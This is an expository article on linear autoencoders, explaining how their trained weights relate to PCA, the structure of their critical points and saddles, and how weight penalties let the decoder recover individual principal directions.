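# Linear autoencoders: what their trained weights recover and what they show about representation learning

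## What is a linear autoencoder, and why study one?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns each input into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder turns the code back into an output the same size as the input. Training reduces the difference between input and output, so the data needs no labels. Most autoencoders apply a nonlinear function to the output of each hidden unit. A linear autoencoder leaves that function out, so the whole network is a product of two matrices.

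Let x be an input with d numbers, such as the brightness values in a patch of an image. The encoder W1 is a k × d matrix, a grid of weights with one row for each of the k hidden units, and each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs. The decoder W2 is a d × k matrix. The code is W1x, the reconstruction is W2W1x, and the product W = W2W1 is the end-to-end map, a single d × d matrix that does everything the network does. When k is smaller than d the hidden layer is a bottleneck. The map W then has rank at most k, which means that its outputs, over all possible inputs, fill a space of at most k dimensions. Some information has to go, and training determines which. It does so by minimising the squared reconstruction loss:

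L(W1, W2) = the average of ‖x − W2W1x‖² over the n training examples

For example, take the eight points (±3, ±2, ±1), which are the corners of a box centred on the origin. The task is to compress each point from three numbers to k = 2.

### Covariance and principal components

The best way to compress the points depends on how they spread out, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. If the data have mean zero, the entry in row i and column j of this d × d matrix is the average product of coordinates i and j. If the examples are the columns of a matrix X, then Σ = XXᵀ/n, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates rise and fall together. For the box, the products of different coordinates average to zero, so Σ has 9, 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

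The coordinates of real data are usually correlated, as neighbouring pixels in an image are. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ still give the data's natural axes. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction u that Σ stretches without turning, so Σu = λu, and the stretch factor λ is its eigenvalue. A covariance matrix always has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Tilting the box changes the coordinates of its corners, but the eigenvectors tilt with it and the eigenvalues stay at λ₁ = 9, λ₂ = 4 and λ₃ = 1. The eigenvectors, ordered from largest variance to smallest, are called the principal directions.

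Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each point by its coordinates along the first k principal directions and drops the rest. Those k directions span the principal subspace, and the reconstruction of a point is the nearest position within it. The error on a point is then just the coordinates that PCA dropped, so the average squared error is the sum of the left-out eigenvalues, a formula that Baldi and Lu (2011), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders*, derive for the autoencoder directly. With k = 1 the box keeps ±3 and loses ±2 and ±1, for an error of 4 + 1 = 5. With k = 2 it loses only ±1, for an error of 1. (The total variance is 14, so one number per point preserves 64% of it and two preserve 93%.)

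No choice of weights gives a linear autoencoder a lower squared error than PCA, as the singular value decomposition (SVD) shows. The SVD factors any matrix as X = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit-length columns and S is diagonal, with non-negative entries called singular values. For centred data, the columns of U are the principal directions, and the singular values are √(nλ₁), √(nλ₂) and so on. By a standard theorem, keeping the k largest singular values and setting the others to zero gives the closest rank-k matrix to X in squared error. A linear autoencoder's reconstructions form the matrix WX, whose rank is at most k, so they can't be closer to X than that. The errors 5 and 1 are therefore the lowest possible for the autoencoder as well as for PCA, and the network reaches them if the rows of W1 are the first k principal directions and W2 is W1ᵀ. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in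 *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, made essentially this argument and proposed the SVD as an alternative to training the network.

### Biases and centring

Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, at each unit. With biases, the reconstruction becomes Wx + c, where c combines the constants from both layers. For any fixed W, the best c is the average of x − Wx, which equals (I − W)μ, where μ is the mean of the data and I is the identity matrix. With this c, the error on an example is (I − W)(x − μ), the same as the error of a bias-free network on data with the mean subtracted. So we can drop the biases and assume centred data without losing generality.

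Baldi and Lu point out that a network without biases generally has different solutions for centred and uncentred data. For example, if the box is centred at (0, 0, 10), the average square of the third coordinate is 101, so the best bias-free network with one hidden unit keeps that coordinate, even though it varies least. Its error is 13, compared with 5 when the data are centred.

### Image patches and equal variances

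Ballard (1987) credited the architecture, a network trained to reconstruct its input, to Hinton and Rumelhart, who helped develop back-propagation, the method of computing a network's gradient layer by layer. An early application was image compression. In *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987) trained a network with 64 inputs, 16 hidden units and 64 outputs on 8 × 8 patches sampled at random from one photograph. With each hidden unit's output rounded to one of 16 levels, the network reproduced the photograph from 1 bit per pixel instead of 8, with a squared error of 0.676% of the image's average squared intensity.

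Cottrell and colleagues used nonlinear hidden units, but during reconstruction the outputs stayed mostly in the range where the nonlinearity is nearly linear, and a purely linear version gave compatible results. They were puzzled that the hidden units all had about the same variance, because the variances of PCA coordinates fall steeply, often by orders of magnitude from first to last. They conjectured that the units covered the space of the leading principal components but in rotated form.

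In the box's example, suppose one hidden unit computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other computes (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Each has variance 6.5, half of 9 + 4, and neither corresponds to a principal direction. Yet the decoder can recover x₁ and x₂ exactly from their sum and difference, so the error is still 1. More generally, replacing W1 by CW1 and W2 by W2C⁻¹, for any invertible k × k matrix C, leaves the end-to-end map unchanged. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, expected gradient descent to arrive at a rather random-looking C, and thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not made the connection with PCA apparent.

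Bourlard and Kamp had meanwhile concluded that nonlinear hidden units are useless for this task, since such a network can at best imitate the SVD by keeping its units in their linear range. A later paper, *Nonlinear autoassociation is not equivalent to PCA*, disputes this as a general claim. Bourlard and Kamp had only 60 speech vectors to test it on, each with 16 numbers compressed to 5, as Bourlard and Kabil (2022) recall in *Autoencoders reloaded*. Back-propagation could not improve on weights taken from the SVD, and it ended at higher errors every time it started from random weights.

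Linear autoencoders are studied for reasons other than computing the answer, which the SVD already gives. Baldi and Hornik acknowledged the usual complaints that linear networks compute only linear functions and that several linear layers always collapse into one. They studied these networks partly because many simulations had persuaded people that gradient descent on neural networks seldom suffers from bad local minima, but no analytical result supported this. They proved that no bad local minima exist in the linear case, which is the simplest. They also cited the image-compression work and Ralph Linsker's simulations, in which layers of linear units developed detectors for oriented edges much like those in the early visual system. Both were interesting more for the internal representation and how it forms than for the function the network computes.

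### Linear in the input, nonlinear in the weights

In *Linear Learning*, Baldi answered the complaint about collapsing layers by taking the architecture as given and asking what happens while it learns. The learning problem is not convex, because the bottleneck restricts the network to a non-convex set of maps. With a one-unit bottleneck (k = 1), for example, a network can keep the first coordinate or the second, but it cannot produce the average of those two maps, which has rank 2. Baldi and Lu describe a common misconception that the problem must be convex, and therefore more or less trivial, because the error is quadratic in W.

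Even without a bottleneck, the loss is not convex in the weights. For a network with one input and one hidden unit, and data of variance 9, the loss is 9(1 − w2w1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, so a convex loss could not be above zero halfway between them, at (0, 0), but the loss there is 9. If one of the two weight matrices is fixed, the loss is convex in the other, because finding it is then ordinary linear regression.

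The same miniature network shows why training is nonlinear in time. Consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. A model with a single weight w and loss λ(1 − w)² closes a constant fraction of its remaining gap in each unit of time. Now split the weight into two equal factors and follow their product a = w2w1:

da/dt = 4λa(1 − a)

A product that starts near zero barely changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off, while one that starts at exactly zero never changes. Only the factorisation is different, and the function is still linear. With full matrices the equations become much harder. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026, *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*) study the version in which the decoder always equals W1ᵀ, and even in that case gradient flow has no general explicit solution.

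This combination makes the model attractive to theorists. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) argues that linear networks are worth studying because their training may show features that are typical of nonlinear networks but that no one-layer linear model could show. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare such solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. They list behaviours that linear networks with several layers share with ordinary deep networks, including loss surfaces dominated by saddles (points of zero gradient from which some direction still leads down), sharp transitions during training, and a strong dependence on the starting weights.

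The best possible error for a linear autoencoder can be computed before training, because nothing linear can beat properly centred PCA on the data used to fit it. For most networks, nobody can specify the representation that training should find, so it is hard to tell whether poor performance comes from the architecture or the training. Bourlard and Kabil compressed the 784 pixels of MNIST images, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 50 numbers. PCA had an error of 9.14 and a trained linear autoencoder 9.01. The autoencoder's slightly lower error presumably comes from the preprocessing or from measuring the error on images not used for fitting. On speech features, compressed from 351 numbers to 250, PCA had an error of 0.0015 and the linear autoencoder 0.005. The architecture can represent the PCA solution exactly, so a gap of more than threefold points to the training, which included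 a small weight penalty and early stopping.

But a linear autoencoder cannot learn any structure beyond covariance, such as clusters or curved surfaces. Multiplying out the loss gives L = tr((I − W)Σ(I − W)ᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries, so the loss depends on the data only through the covariance matrix Σ. A smooth cloud of points with variances 9, 4 and 1 along the same axes would therefore produce the same loss, and hence the same training, as the eight corners of the box.

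### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

Papers on linear networks use the word "overparameterised" for two situations that have little to do with each other.

One is redundant parameters, meaning extra width or depth that doesn't change which end-to-end maps the network can compute. The box network already has some redundancy, since its two matrices hold 12 weights but the choice of C accounts for 4 degrees of freedom, leaving W with only 8. Without a bottleneck, the redundancy can grow indefinitely. Widening the hidden layer from 3 units to 300 increases the number of weights from 18 to 1,800, but the network can still compute only 3 × 3 matrices. The same is true of depth, since Baldi showed that a deeper linear network can produce exactly the maps that its narrowest layer allows. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, use "overparametrized"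 in this sense while assuming at least as many examples as input dimensions. Under their assumptions, the best W is unique, and infinitely many settings of the weights produce it.

The other situation is having fewer examples than dimensions, n below d. The best W itself is then no longer unique. Suppose the training set contains only the corners (3, 2, 1) and (3, −2, 1), and take the mean to be zero as before. With k = 2, any map that leaves the plane through these two points and the origin unchanged has zero training loss, whatever it does to the perpendicular direction (1, 0, −3). On the unseen corner (3, 2, −1), the map that sends this direction to zero has a squared error of 3.6. Other maps with zero training loss have larger errors on this corner, with no upper limit.

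This is the relevant sense in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025), which associates the "over-parameterized regime" of linear denoising autoencoders (networks that learn to remove added noise) with double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The same condition appears in experiments in *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), which uses PCA or a trained autoencoder to compress unlabelled data before a regression. The linear autoencoder differs from PCA only when there are fewer unlabelled examples than input dimensions.

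Golikov and colleagues vary the width of the hidden layer and the number of training examples separately. When the hidden layer is far wider than the input and the number of examples is comparable to the input dimension, each eigenvector of the training covariance evolves independently, along the same S-shaped curve as the miniature network above. When there are far fewer examples than input dimensions and the width is comparable to the input dimension, the limit is described by an infinite chain of coupled equations, which they have to truncate and solve numerically.

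## What does plain training recover?

The SVD shows how low the error of a linear autoencoder can go, but not whether training gets there. Gradient descent can stop at any critical point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Baldi and Hornik worked out all the critical points and proved that, in terms of the end-to-end map W, only the PCA solution is a minimum. Their proof takes a few lines of algebra and assumes that the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, meaning the data vary in every direction.

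### From zero gradient to principal directions

First fix the decoder W2 and look for the best encoder. Every output is a combination of the decoder's k columns, so if those columns are linearly independent, the outputs fill a k-dimensional plane through the origin. The gradient with respect to W1 is zero when

W2ᵀ(I − W2W1)Σ = 0

Because Σ is invertible, it cancels, and solving for W1 gives

W1 = (W2ᵀW2)⁻¹W2ᵀ

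This matrix is the pseudoinverse of W2. It doesn't depend on the data, because the best reconstruction of a point is the nearest position in the decoder's plane, wherever the other points are. The end-to-end map P = W2W1 is therefore the orthogonal projection onto that plane, so it is symmetric, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once (P² = P).

At a critical point the decoder must also be the best one for its encoder, and this is where the data come in. The gradient with respect to W2 is zero when (I − P)ΣW1ᵀ = 0. Multiplying on the right by W2ᵀ turns this into (I − P)ΣP = 0, or

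ΣP = PΣP

The right-hand side is symmetric, so the left-hand side is too. Therefore ΣP equals its transpose, PΣ, which means the projection commutes with the covariance matrix.

Let u be a principal direction with eigenvalue λ. Then Σ(Pu) = P(Σu) = λ(Pu), so Pu is zero or an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue as u. If all the eigenvalues are different, Pu must be a multiple of u, say cu. Because P² = P, we have c² = c, so c is 0 or 1. The map therefore leaves k of the principal directions unchanged and maps the others to zero.

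The loss at such a point is the sum of the deleted eigenvalues, which is lowest when the map keeps the first k. It remains to check that the other choices are not local minima. If the map keeps u_i but deletes some u_j of larger variance, rotate the kept direction from u_i towards u_j by an angle θ. The variance along the rotated direction is λ_i cos²θ + λ_j sin²θ, so the loss changes by

−(λ_j − λ_i) sin²θ

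The loss falls as soon as the rotation starts and keeps falling until θ reaches 90°, when u_j has replaced u_i. Changing W1 alone raises the loss, because W1 is already the best encoder for W2, so the starting point is a saddle.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Baldi and Hornik's theorem is as follows. Suppose that Σ is invertible and its d eigenvalues are all different. Then every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, and at every one of them W is the orthogonal projection onto the principal subspace. All other critical points are saddles, where W is the projection onto some other set of at most k principal directions. (The original version also covers networks that predict separate targets. There, W first performs ordinary least-squares regression and then projects the prediction onto k eigenvectors of the predictions' covariance.)

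Baldi and Hornik considered both assumptions mild because a little noise in the data is normally enough to satisfy them. Noise is enough only when there are more examples than dimensions. With fewer examples, Σ is never invertible, however noisy the data.

The best map is unique as long as λ_k is strictly larger than λ_{k+1}, even if other eigenvalues are equal. If the box had variances 9, 4 and 4, the best network would keep the first direction plus any one direction in the plane of the other two, always with a loss of 4, so the best map would not be unique. If the variances were 4, 4 and 1, every best network would still keep the first two coordinates. A tie within the first k eigenvalues affects only the individual axes. PCA cannot determine those axes either because, as *σ-PCA* (2023) points out, variance alone cannot separate components that have the same variance.

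Ties don't create bad minima either. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, prove this assuming only that the input covariance is invertible. From every saddle, they construct a path of decreasing loss to the global minimum, using rotations like the one above and steps that add a missing direction. For an autoencoder, optimising the encoder alone makes W an orthogonal projection, and among projections the loss is the total variance minus the variance kept. They call this set of projections the critical thalweg, after the geographical term for the line along the bottom of a valley. In their simulations, with 200 hidden units and targets equal to the inputs plus a little noise, gradient descent from random weights came close to the thalweg and then continued downhill along it, and no run stopped at a saddle.

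### Counting the saddles

The box has three critical points at which both hidden units are in full use, and only one of them is a minimum. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, give a formula for the number of independent directions in weight space that lead down from each. If the map keeps the principal directions i₁ < i₂ < … < i_k, the number is

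(i₁ − 1) + (i₂ − 2) + … + (i_k − k)

The term i_j − j is the number of deleted directions with larger variance than the j-th kept one, and each of them gives one rotation that lowers the loss. From {1, 3}, the only such rotation turns direction 3 into direction 2 and lowers the loss from 4 to 1. From {2, 3}, there are two such rotations. Turning direction 2 into direction 1 lowers the loss from 9 to 4 and leads to the saddle at {1, 3}, and turning direction 3 into direction 1 lowers it from 9 to 1.

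There are also saddles at which W has a rank ℓ below k, so that some of the hidden layer's capacity goes unused. These have (k − ℓ)(d − ℓ) further descending directions, because each of the k − ℓ spare units could pick up any of the d − ℓ missing directions. With these included, the box has seven kinds of critical point:

| Principal directions kept | Loss | Descending directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
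| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 only | 5 | 2 |
| 2 only | 10 | 3 |
| 3 only | 13 | 4 |
| none | 14 | 6 |

Kunin and colleagues remark that, without a penalty, the encoder and decoder are pseudoinverses of each other at every critical point. This is true at full rank but can fail at lower rank. For example, suppose both columns of the decoder are u₁, the encoder's first row is u₁ᵀ, and its second row is zero. The gradient is zero and the map keeps only the u₁ direction, but the encoder is not the decoder's pseudoinverse, which has both rows equal to u₁ᵀ/2.

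In general, the number of full-rank critical points, not counting the choice of C, is the number of ways to choose k directions from d, which grows quickly. In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019) used a network with 16 inputs and 4 hidden units, which has one minimum and 2,516 saddles when lower ranks are included. Because they knew the full list, they could test the numerical methods that researchers use to search for critical points of nonlinear networks. The methods found real critical points, but the samples were biased. The tolerance for treating a small gradient as zero also had to be very strict, or the points found did not have the same properties as true critical points. Both problems are reasons for caution about surveys of saddles and minima in networks where nobody has the full list.

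Thousands of saddles need not stop training, because in a network with one hidden layer the loss curves downward in at least one direction at each of them. Gradient flow converges to a saddle only from exceptional starting weights, which random initialization almost never produces. For instance, if all the weights to and from the box's first coordinate start at exactly zero, their gradients are also zero, so they never change. The network then learns the other two coordinates and approaches the saddle with loss 9. Baldi and Hornik thought that getting stuck was especially unlikely when, as is usual, the weights are updated after one or a few examples, since such steps do not follow the true gradient.

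### Why the individual directions are lost

As in the earlier sum-and-difference example, the decoder's columns only have to span the principal subspace. Let U_k be the matrix whose columns are the first k principal directions. Each column of W2 is some combination of them, so W2 = U_kC for an invertible k × k matrix C. Taking the pseudoinverse gives the encoder:

W2 = U_kC and W1 = C⁻¹U_kᵀ

Every invertible C gives a global minimum, and every global minimum has this form. (Compared with the earlier description of this symmetry, C and C⁻¹ have swapped places.)

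For the box, take the C with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the two hidden units compute

h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂

The decoder outputs 2h₁ + h₂ for the first coordinate, h₁ + h₂ for the second and 0 for the third. For example, the corner (3, 2, 1) has the code (1, 1) and the reconstruction (3, 2, 0), so its error is 1. The other corners also have an error of 1.

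Almost everything else about the code differs from PCA. The PCA coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 9 and 4, while these hidden units have variances 13 and 25 and a correlation of −0.94. Each unit mixes both principal directions, and the one with more variance gives more weight to the second direction than to the first. A suitable C can give the code any invertible covariance matrix, so the eigenvalues can't be inferred from the variances of the hidden units.

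Distances between codes are just as arbitrary. In PCA coordinates, the corner (3, 2, 1) is furthest from the two corners that start with (−3, −2), at a distance of 7.2. In the code above, those two corners are 2.8 away from it, and all the others are more than 8 away except (3, 2, −1), which has the same code as (3, 2, 1).

In this example, taking the SVD of the decoder does not recover the directions either. Its left singular vectors are perpendicular, but the first is about (0.85, 0.53, 0), which is again a mixture. When Kunin and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder with nine hidden units on 10,000 MNIST digits without a penalty, the decoder's left singular vectors also did not match the principal directions. The map W cannot be used to find the directions because it sends every vector in the principal subspace to itself, including u₁, u₂ and all their mixtures. *PCAE* (2026) gives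 the same description of the optimal weights and notes that unequal penalties on the hidden units, or modified loss functions, can restore the ordered axes.

### What two trained networks have in common

Two training runs of the same linear autoencoder, on the same data but from different random weights, produce the same W if both reach the minimum. The trained networks therefore have the same principal subspace and reconstruct every input identically, including inputs outside the training set. Baldi and Lu point out that the error on a new input is its squared distance from that subspace, and that feeding a reconstruction back into the network returns it unchanged, since W² = W. In the box's example, the network maps (3, 2, 0) to itself.

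The two networks will generally differ in what each hidden unit represents, the order of the units and each unit's variance. Wendin and Altafini describe how each run of gradient flow converges to one of the equivalent solutions, depending on the starting weights. The C in a trained network therefore partly reflects its initialisation.

Still, the codes are related by an invertible linear map, so they contain the same information. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the same predictions from either code, because the regression weights can compensate for the difference in C. But clustering, nearest-neighbour search and interpretations of single units can differ between the two codes.

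### Deeper linear networks

Extra layers don't change the best map a linear network can produce, because only the width of the narrowest layer limits which maps are possible. Roweis and Brody (1999), in *Linear Heteroencoders*, add that the best map's outputs on the training data stay the same even if the units before the bottleneck are nonlinear, as long as every later layer is linear. But a deeper network's weights have more freedom, because every hidden layer has its own invertible matrix, and layers wider than the bottleneck can contain weights that cancel out of the product.

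Baldi and Hornik expected the main features of the loss landscape to hold in networks with several hidden layers. Lejay and colleagues proved that networks of any depth have no bad local minima, but networks with three or more weight matrices have a new kind of saddle, one with no negative curvature. Networks with a single unit in each layer and data of variance 9 show the difference. With two weights, the loss is 9(1 − w2w1)², which near zero is approximately 9 − 18w2w1 and curves downward when both weights grow together. With three weights, it is approximately 9 − 18w3w2w1, which has no quadratic term, so the surface at zero is flat to second order. Raising every weight from zero to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.18 with two weights but by only 0.018 with three.

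Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, identify exactly which saddles are of this kind, under assumptions like Baldi and Hornik's. A saddle that keeps the wrong directions always has negative curvature. The flat saddles all keep the first r principal directions for some r below the bottleneck width, so each is the best possible map of rank r. For the box, their losses are 14 (no directions) and 5 (direction 1 only).

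Whether such a point is flat depends on the individual matrices, not just their product. Suppose a network for the box has two hidden layers of two units each and has learned only direction 1. If the middle matrix already connects the spare unit in one hidden layer to the spare unit in the other, small changes to the first and last matrices together can add direction 2, and the loss has negative curvature. If all three matrices have rank 1, adding direction 2 requires changing all three at once, which affects the loss only at third order. In both cases, the network computes the same map and has a loss of 5.

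Achour and colleagues tested what difference this makes by training a linear network with five weight matrices using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They started it near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. The network left saddles with negative curvature quickly but usually spent many epochs near the flat ones, where the loss curve looked like that of a network that had finished training.

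The guarantees for deep networks are correspondingly weaker. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows that a critical point has negative curvature unless its map is the best possible for its rank. The result doesn't guarantee negative curvature when the map is the best for its rank but that rank is too low. For the box, negative curvature would rule out ending at {1, 3} from almost every start, but this argument alone cannot rule out ending at {1}.

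### When bad minima return

The theorem depends on squared error. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) shows that, for any smooth convex loss on W, a linear network has bad local minima exactly when the loss has them on the set of matrices the bottleneck allows. Squared error has none on that set, but other convex losses can. Without a bottleneck, the set includes all matrices, so smooth convex losses have no bad local minima, as Wendin and Altafini note in their survey.

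Restrictions on the weights can also create bad minima. Baldi and Lu call it a misconception that linear networks with squared error never have any, and give the example of missing connections, which fix some weights at zero. Another common restriction is to tie the weights, so that the decoder always equals W1ᵀ. Suppose there are two inputs, the first with variance 1 and the second always zero, and a single hidden unit with tied weights (a, b). The loss is

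(1 − a²)² + a²b² = 1 + a²(b² − 2 + a²)

The best weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which give zero loss. But if b² is above 2 and a is zero, the loss is 1, and any small change in a raises it. A network that starts with a large weight on the useless input can therefore get stuck without learning anything about the useful one. Golikov and colleagues find that gradient flow in tied networks can get trapped away from the PCA optimum, depending on the starting weights.

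With a separate decoder, the same point is only a saddle. While a is zero, the decoder's weight for the first input can grow without raising the loss, and increasing a then lowers it. The trap also disappears if the second input has even a tiny variance, because b then drifts towards 1, and once b² drops below 2, moving a away from zero lowers the loss.

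## Can the weights recover individual principal directions?

In *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, Plaut (2018) proposed recovering the principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder by taking the SVD of its decoder. When the 60,000 MNIST training images were each compressed to 16 numbers, the decoder's columns looked nothing like the principal directions, but its left singular vectors matched them closely, apart from seven that had the opposite sign. On 11,788 photographs of birds, each with 196,608 numbers, the same procedure gave 36 coordinates that were nearly uncorrelated and ordered by variance, as PCA coordinates should be. The paper originally included a theorem that this works for any decoder that minimises the plain reconstruction loss.

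The theorem is false. One counterexample is the optimal decoder given earlier for the box. Its columns are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and its left singular vectors mix the first two principal directions. The theorem and the experiments surprised Kunin and colleagues, who looked at Plaut's code and found that training had included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Plaut retracted the theorem after they got in touch. In the revised paper, Plaut calls the statement a hypothesis, notes that the earlier proof was wrong, and mentions weight decay only as an aid to optimisation.

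*PCAE* still gives the older reading, crediting Plaut with showing that linear autoencoders recover the components themselves under certain conditions on the initial weights and the path of optimisation. But recovery depends on the penalty rather than on those conditions.

### What the sum penalty does

The sum penalty adds the squared entries of both weight matrices to the loss:

L(W1, W2) + α(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²)

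Without the penalty on squared weights, an invertible matrix C can mix the hidden units and leave the loss unchanged. With the penalty, some mixtures have a higher loss than others. The squared weights of the counterexample's decoder and encoder add up to 7 + 7 = 14, while those of the PCA solution add up to 2 + 2 = 4. The sum-and-difference code also has a total of 4, because its units are a rotation and reflection of the PCA coordinates. The penalty therefore rules out the counterexample's mixture but not the sum-and-difference code.

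Kunin and colleagues proved that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every critical point of the penalised loss, including the saddles. To see why, write R = (I − W)Σ. The two gradients are zero when

W2ᵀR = αW1 and RW1ᵀ = αW2

Multiplying the second equation on the right by W2ᵀ gives RWᵀ = αW2W2ᵀ. Since R = R(I − W)ᵀ + RWᵀ, it follows that

R = (I − W)Σ(I − W)ᵀ + αW2W2ᵀ

Both terms on the right are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so the same is true of R. Because R is symmetric, the transpose of the second gradient equation is W1R = αW2ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from this one and collecting terms gives

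(W1 − W2ᵀ)(R + αI) = 0

The eigenvalues of R + αI are all at least α, so it is invertible, and therefore W1 = W2ᵀ.

The rest of the solution follows quickly. The end-to-end map is now W = W2W2ᵀ, which is symmetric. Since R = Σ − WΣ is symmetric too, W commutes with Σ. If the eigenvalues of Σ are all different, each principal direction u_i must then be an eigenvector of W, with some eigenvalue c_i. Substituting this into RWᵀ = αW2W2ᵀ gives

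(1 − c_i)λ_i c_i = αc_i

so c_i is either 0 or 1 − α/λ_i. A matrix of the form W2W2ᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, which rules out the second option when λ_i is below α. At the minimum, the network keeps the first k principal directions, except any whose eigenvalue is below α, and shrinks each by its own factor. The other critical points are saddles, so the penalty does not create bad local minima.

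If all k directions survive, the decoder is

W2 = U_kDQᵀ

where D is diagonal with entries √(1 − α/λ_i), and Q can be any orthogonal k × k matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). This is an SVD of the decoder. The entries of D are all different, so the left singular vectors are the principal directions and nothing else, up to sign.

For the box with α = 2, the map scales the first direction by 1 − 2/9 = 7/9 and the second by 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. It reconstructs the corner (3, 2, 1) as (7/3, 1, 0). One optimal decoder has columns of about (0.62, 0.5, 0) and (0.62, −0.5, 0), so both hidden units still mix the two directions. But multiplying this decoder by its transpose gives a diagonal matrix with entries 7/9, 1/2 and 0, so the SVD returns the coordinate axes.

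The SVD can identify the individual principal directions only because the penalty shrinks the decoder's singular values by different amounts. If the decoder's columns were perpendicular and of length 1, as in the sum-and-difference code, both singular values would be 1, and the SVD could return any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane. With a very small penalty, the singular values differ only slightly. For α = 0.01 they are about 0.9994 and 0.9987, so training has to get very close to the minimum before the singular vectors are reliable.

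The decoder's singular values also give the variances. If s_i is the i-th singular value, then λ_i = α/(1 − s_i²). For the box, this gives 2/(2/9) = 9 and 2/(1/2) = 4. Kunin and colleagues propose this as an algorithm for PCA that trains with the sum penalty and then takes the SVD of the decoder. The SVD takes little compute because the decoder has only k columns.

### Why small directions vanish

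With balanced weights, keeping direction i at strength c adds c to the squared size of each matrix. The direction's contribution to the total loss is then

λ_i(1 − c)² + 2αc

At c = 0, this has slope 2α − 2λ_i. If λ_i is below α, any positive c adds more penalty than it removes error, so the best strength is exactly zero. With α = 5, for example, the network for the box shrinks direction 1 to 4/9 and drops direction 2, despite having a spare hidden unit. More data would not help, because the threshold depends only on the variance.

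The product penalty, α‖W2W1‖², behaves differently. It costs αc² instead of 2αc, and the best strength is λ_i/(λ_i + α), which is never zero. (Adding noise to the inputs amounts, on average, to a penalty of this kind.) For the box, the two penalties scale the directions as follows:

| Penalty | α | Direction 1 (variance 9) | Direction 2 (variance 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 5 | 0.44 | 0 |
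| Product | 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Product | 5 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The product penalty depends on the weights only through W, so mixing the hidden units with any invertible C still leaves the loss unchanged. The decoder's singular vectors are therefore as arbitrary as they are without a penalty. But W itself now identifies the principal directions, because either penalty makes W shrink the data by different amounts along them.

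Kunin and colleagues checked these predictions on 20 random points in 20 dimensions, constructed so that the data matrix had singular values 1, 2, …, 20. They used k = 10 and a penalty of 10 in a loss that sums the errors over the points, which corresponds to α = 0.5 in the averaged loss used here. After 4,000 epochs of training, the singular vectors of W matched the principal directions under both penalties, but not without a penalty. Only the sum penalty made the encoder and the transposed decoder converge to each other. When they varied the penalty strength, the eigenvalues of W followed the predicted curves.

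They also repeated their MNIST experiment with each penalty. The decoder's left singular vectors matched the principal directions only under the sum penalty. Plaut's experiments are consistent with this result.

Kunin and colleagues also saw a possible use for the symmetry in neuroscience. Back-propagation sends errors backwards through the transposes of the forward weights, but the brain has no known mechanism for copying connection strengths from one pathway to another. Their result suggests that forward and feedback connections could come to match without copying if each pair of layers learned to reconstruct its activity under weight decay. They report that a method based on this idea was competitive with back-propagation on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

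### Giving each hidden unit its own direction

Under the sum penalty, single hidden units still have no meaning of their own, because the rotation Q is arbitrary. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed this freedom by giving each unit a different penalty. Unit i has strength α_i, which applies to its row of the encoder and its column of the decoder, and the strengths satisfy

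0 < α₁ < α₂ < … < α_k < λ_k

The encoder is again the transpose of the decoder at every critical point. At every minimum, column i of the decoder is u_i multiplied by √(1 − α_i/λ_i), up to sign, so each column lies along one principal direction and the columns are in order of variance. All local minima are still global.

The order comes from matching large weights with small penalties. Suppose the first two columns of the decoder point along u₁ and u₂ and have squared lengths c₁ and c₂. Rotating these two units by an angle θ leaves W unchanged, but the penalty changes by

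2(α₂ − α₁)(c₁ − c₂) sin²θ

The increase is positive because the first unit has the larger weights and the smaller penalty. For the box with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 2, the squared lengths are 8/9 and 1/2, so the increase is (7/9) sin²θ. If the two penalty strengths were equal, the increase would be zero at every angle, so a uniform penalty cannot align the units.

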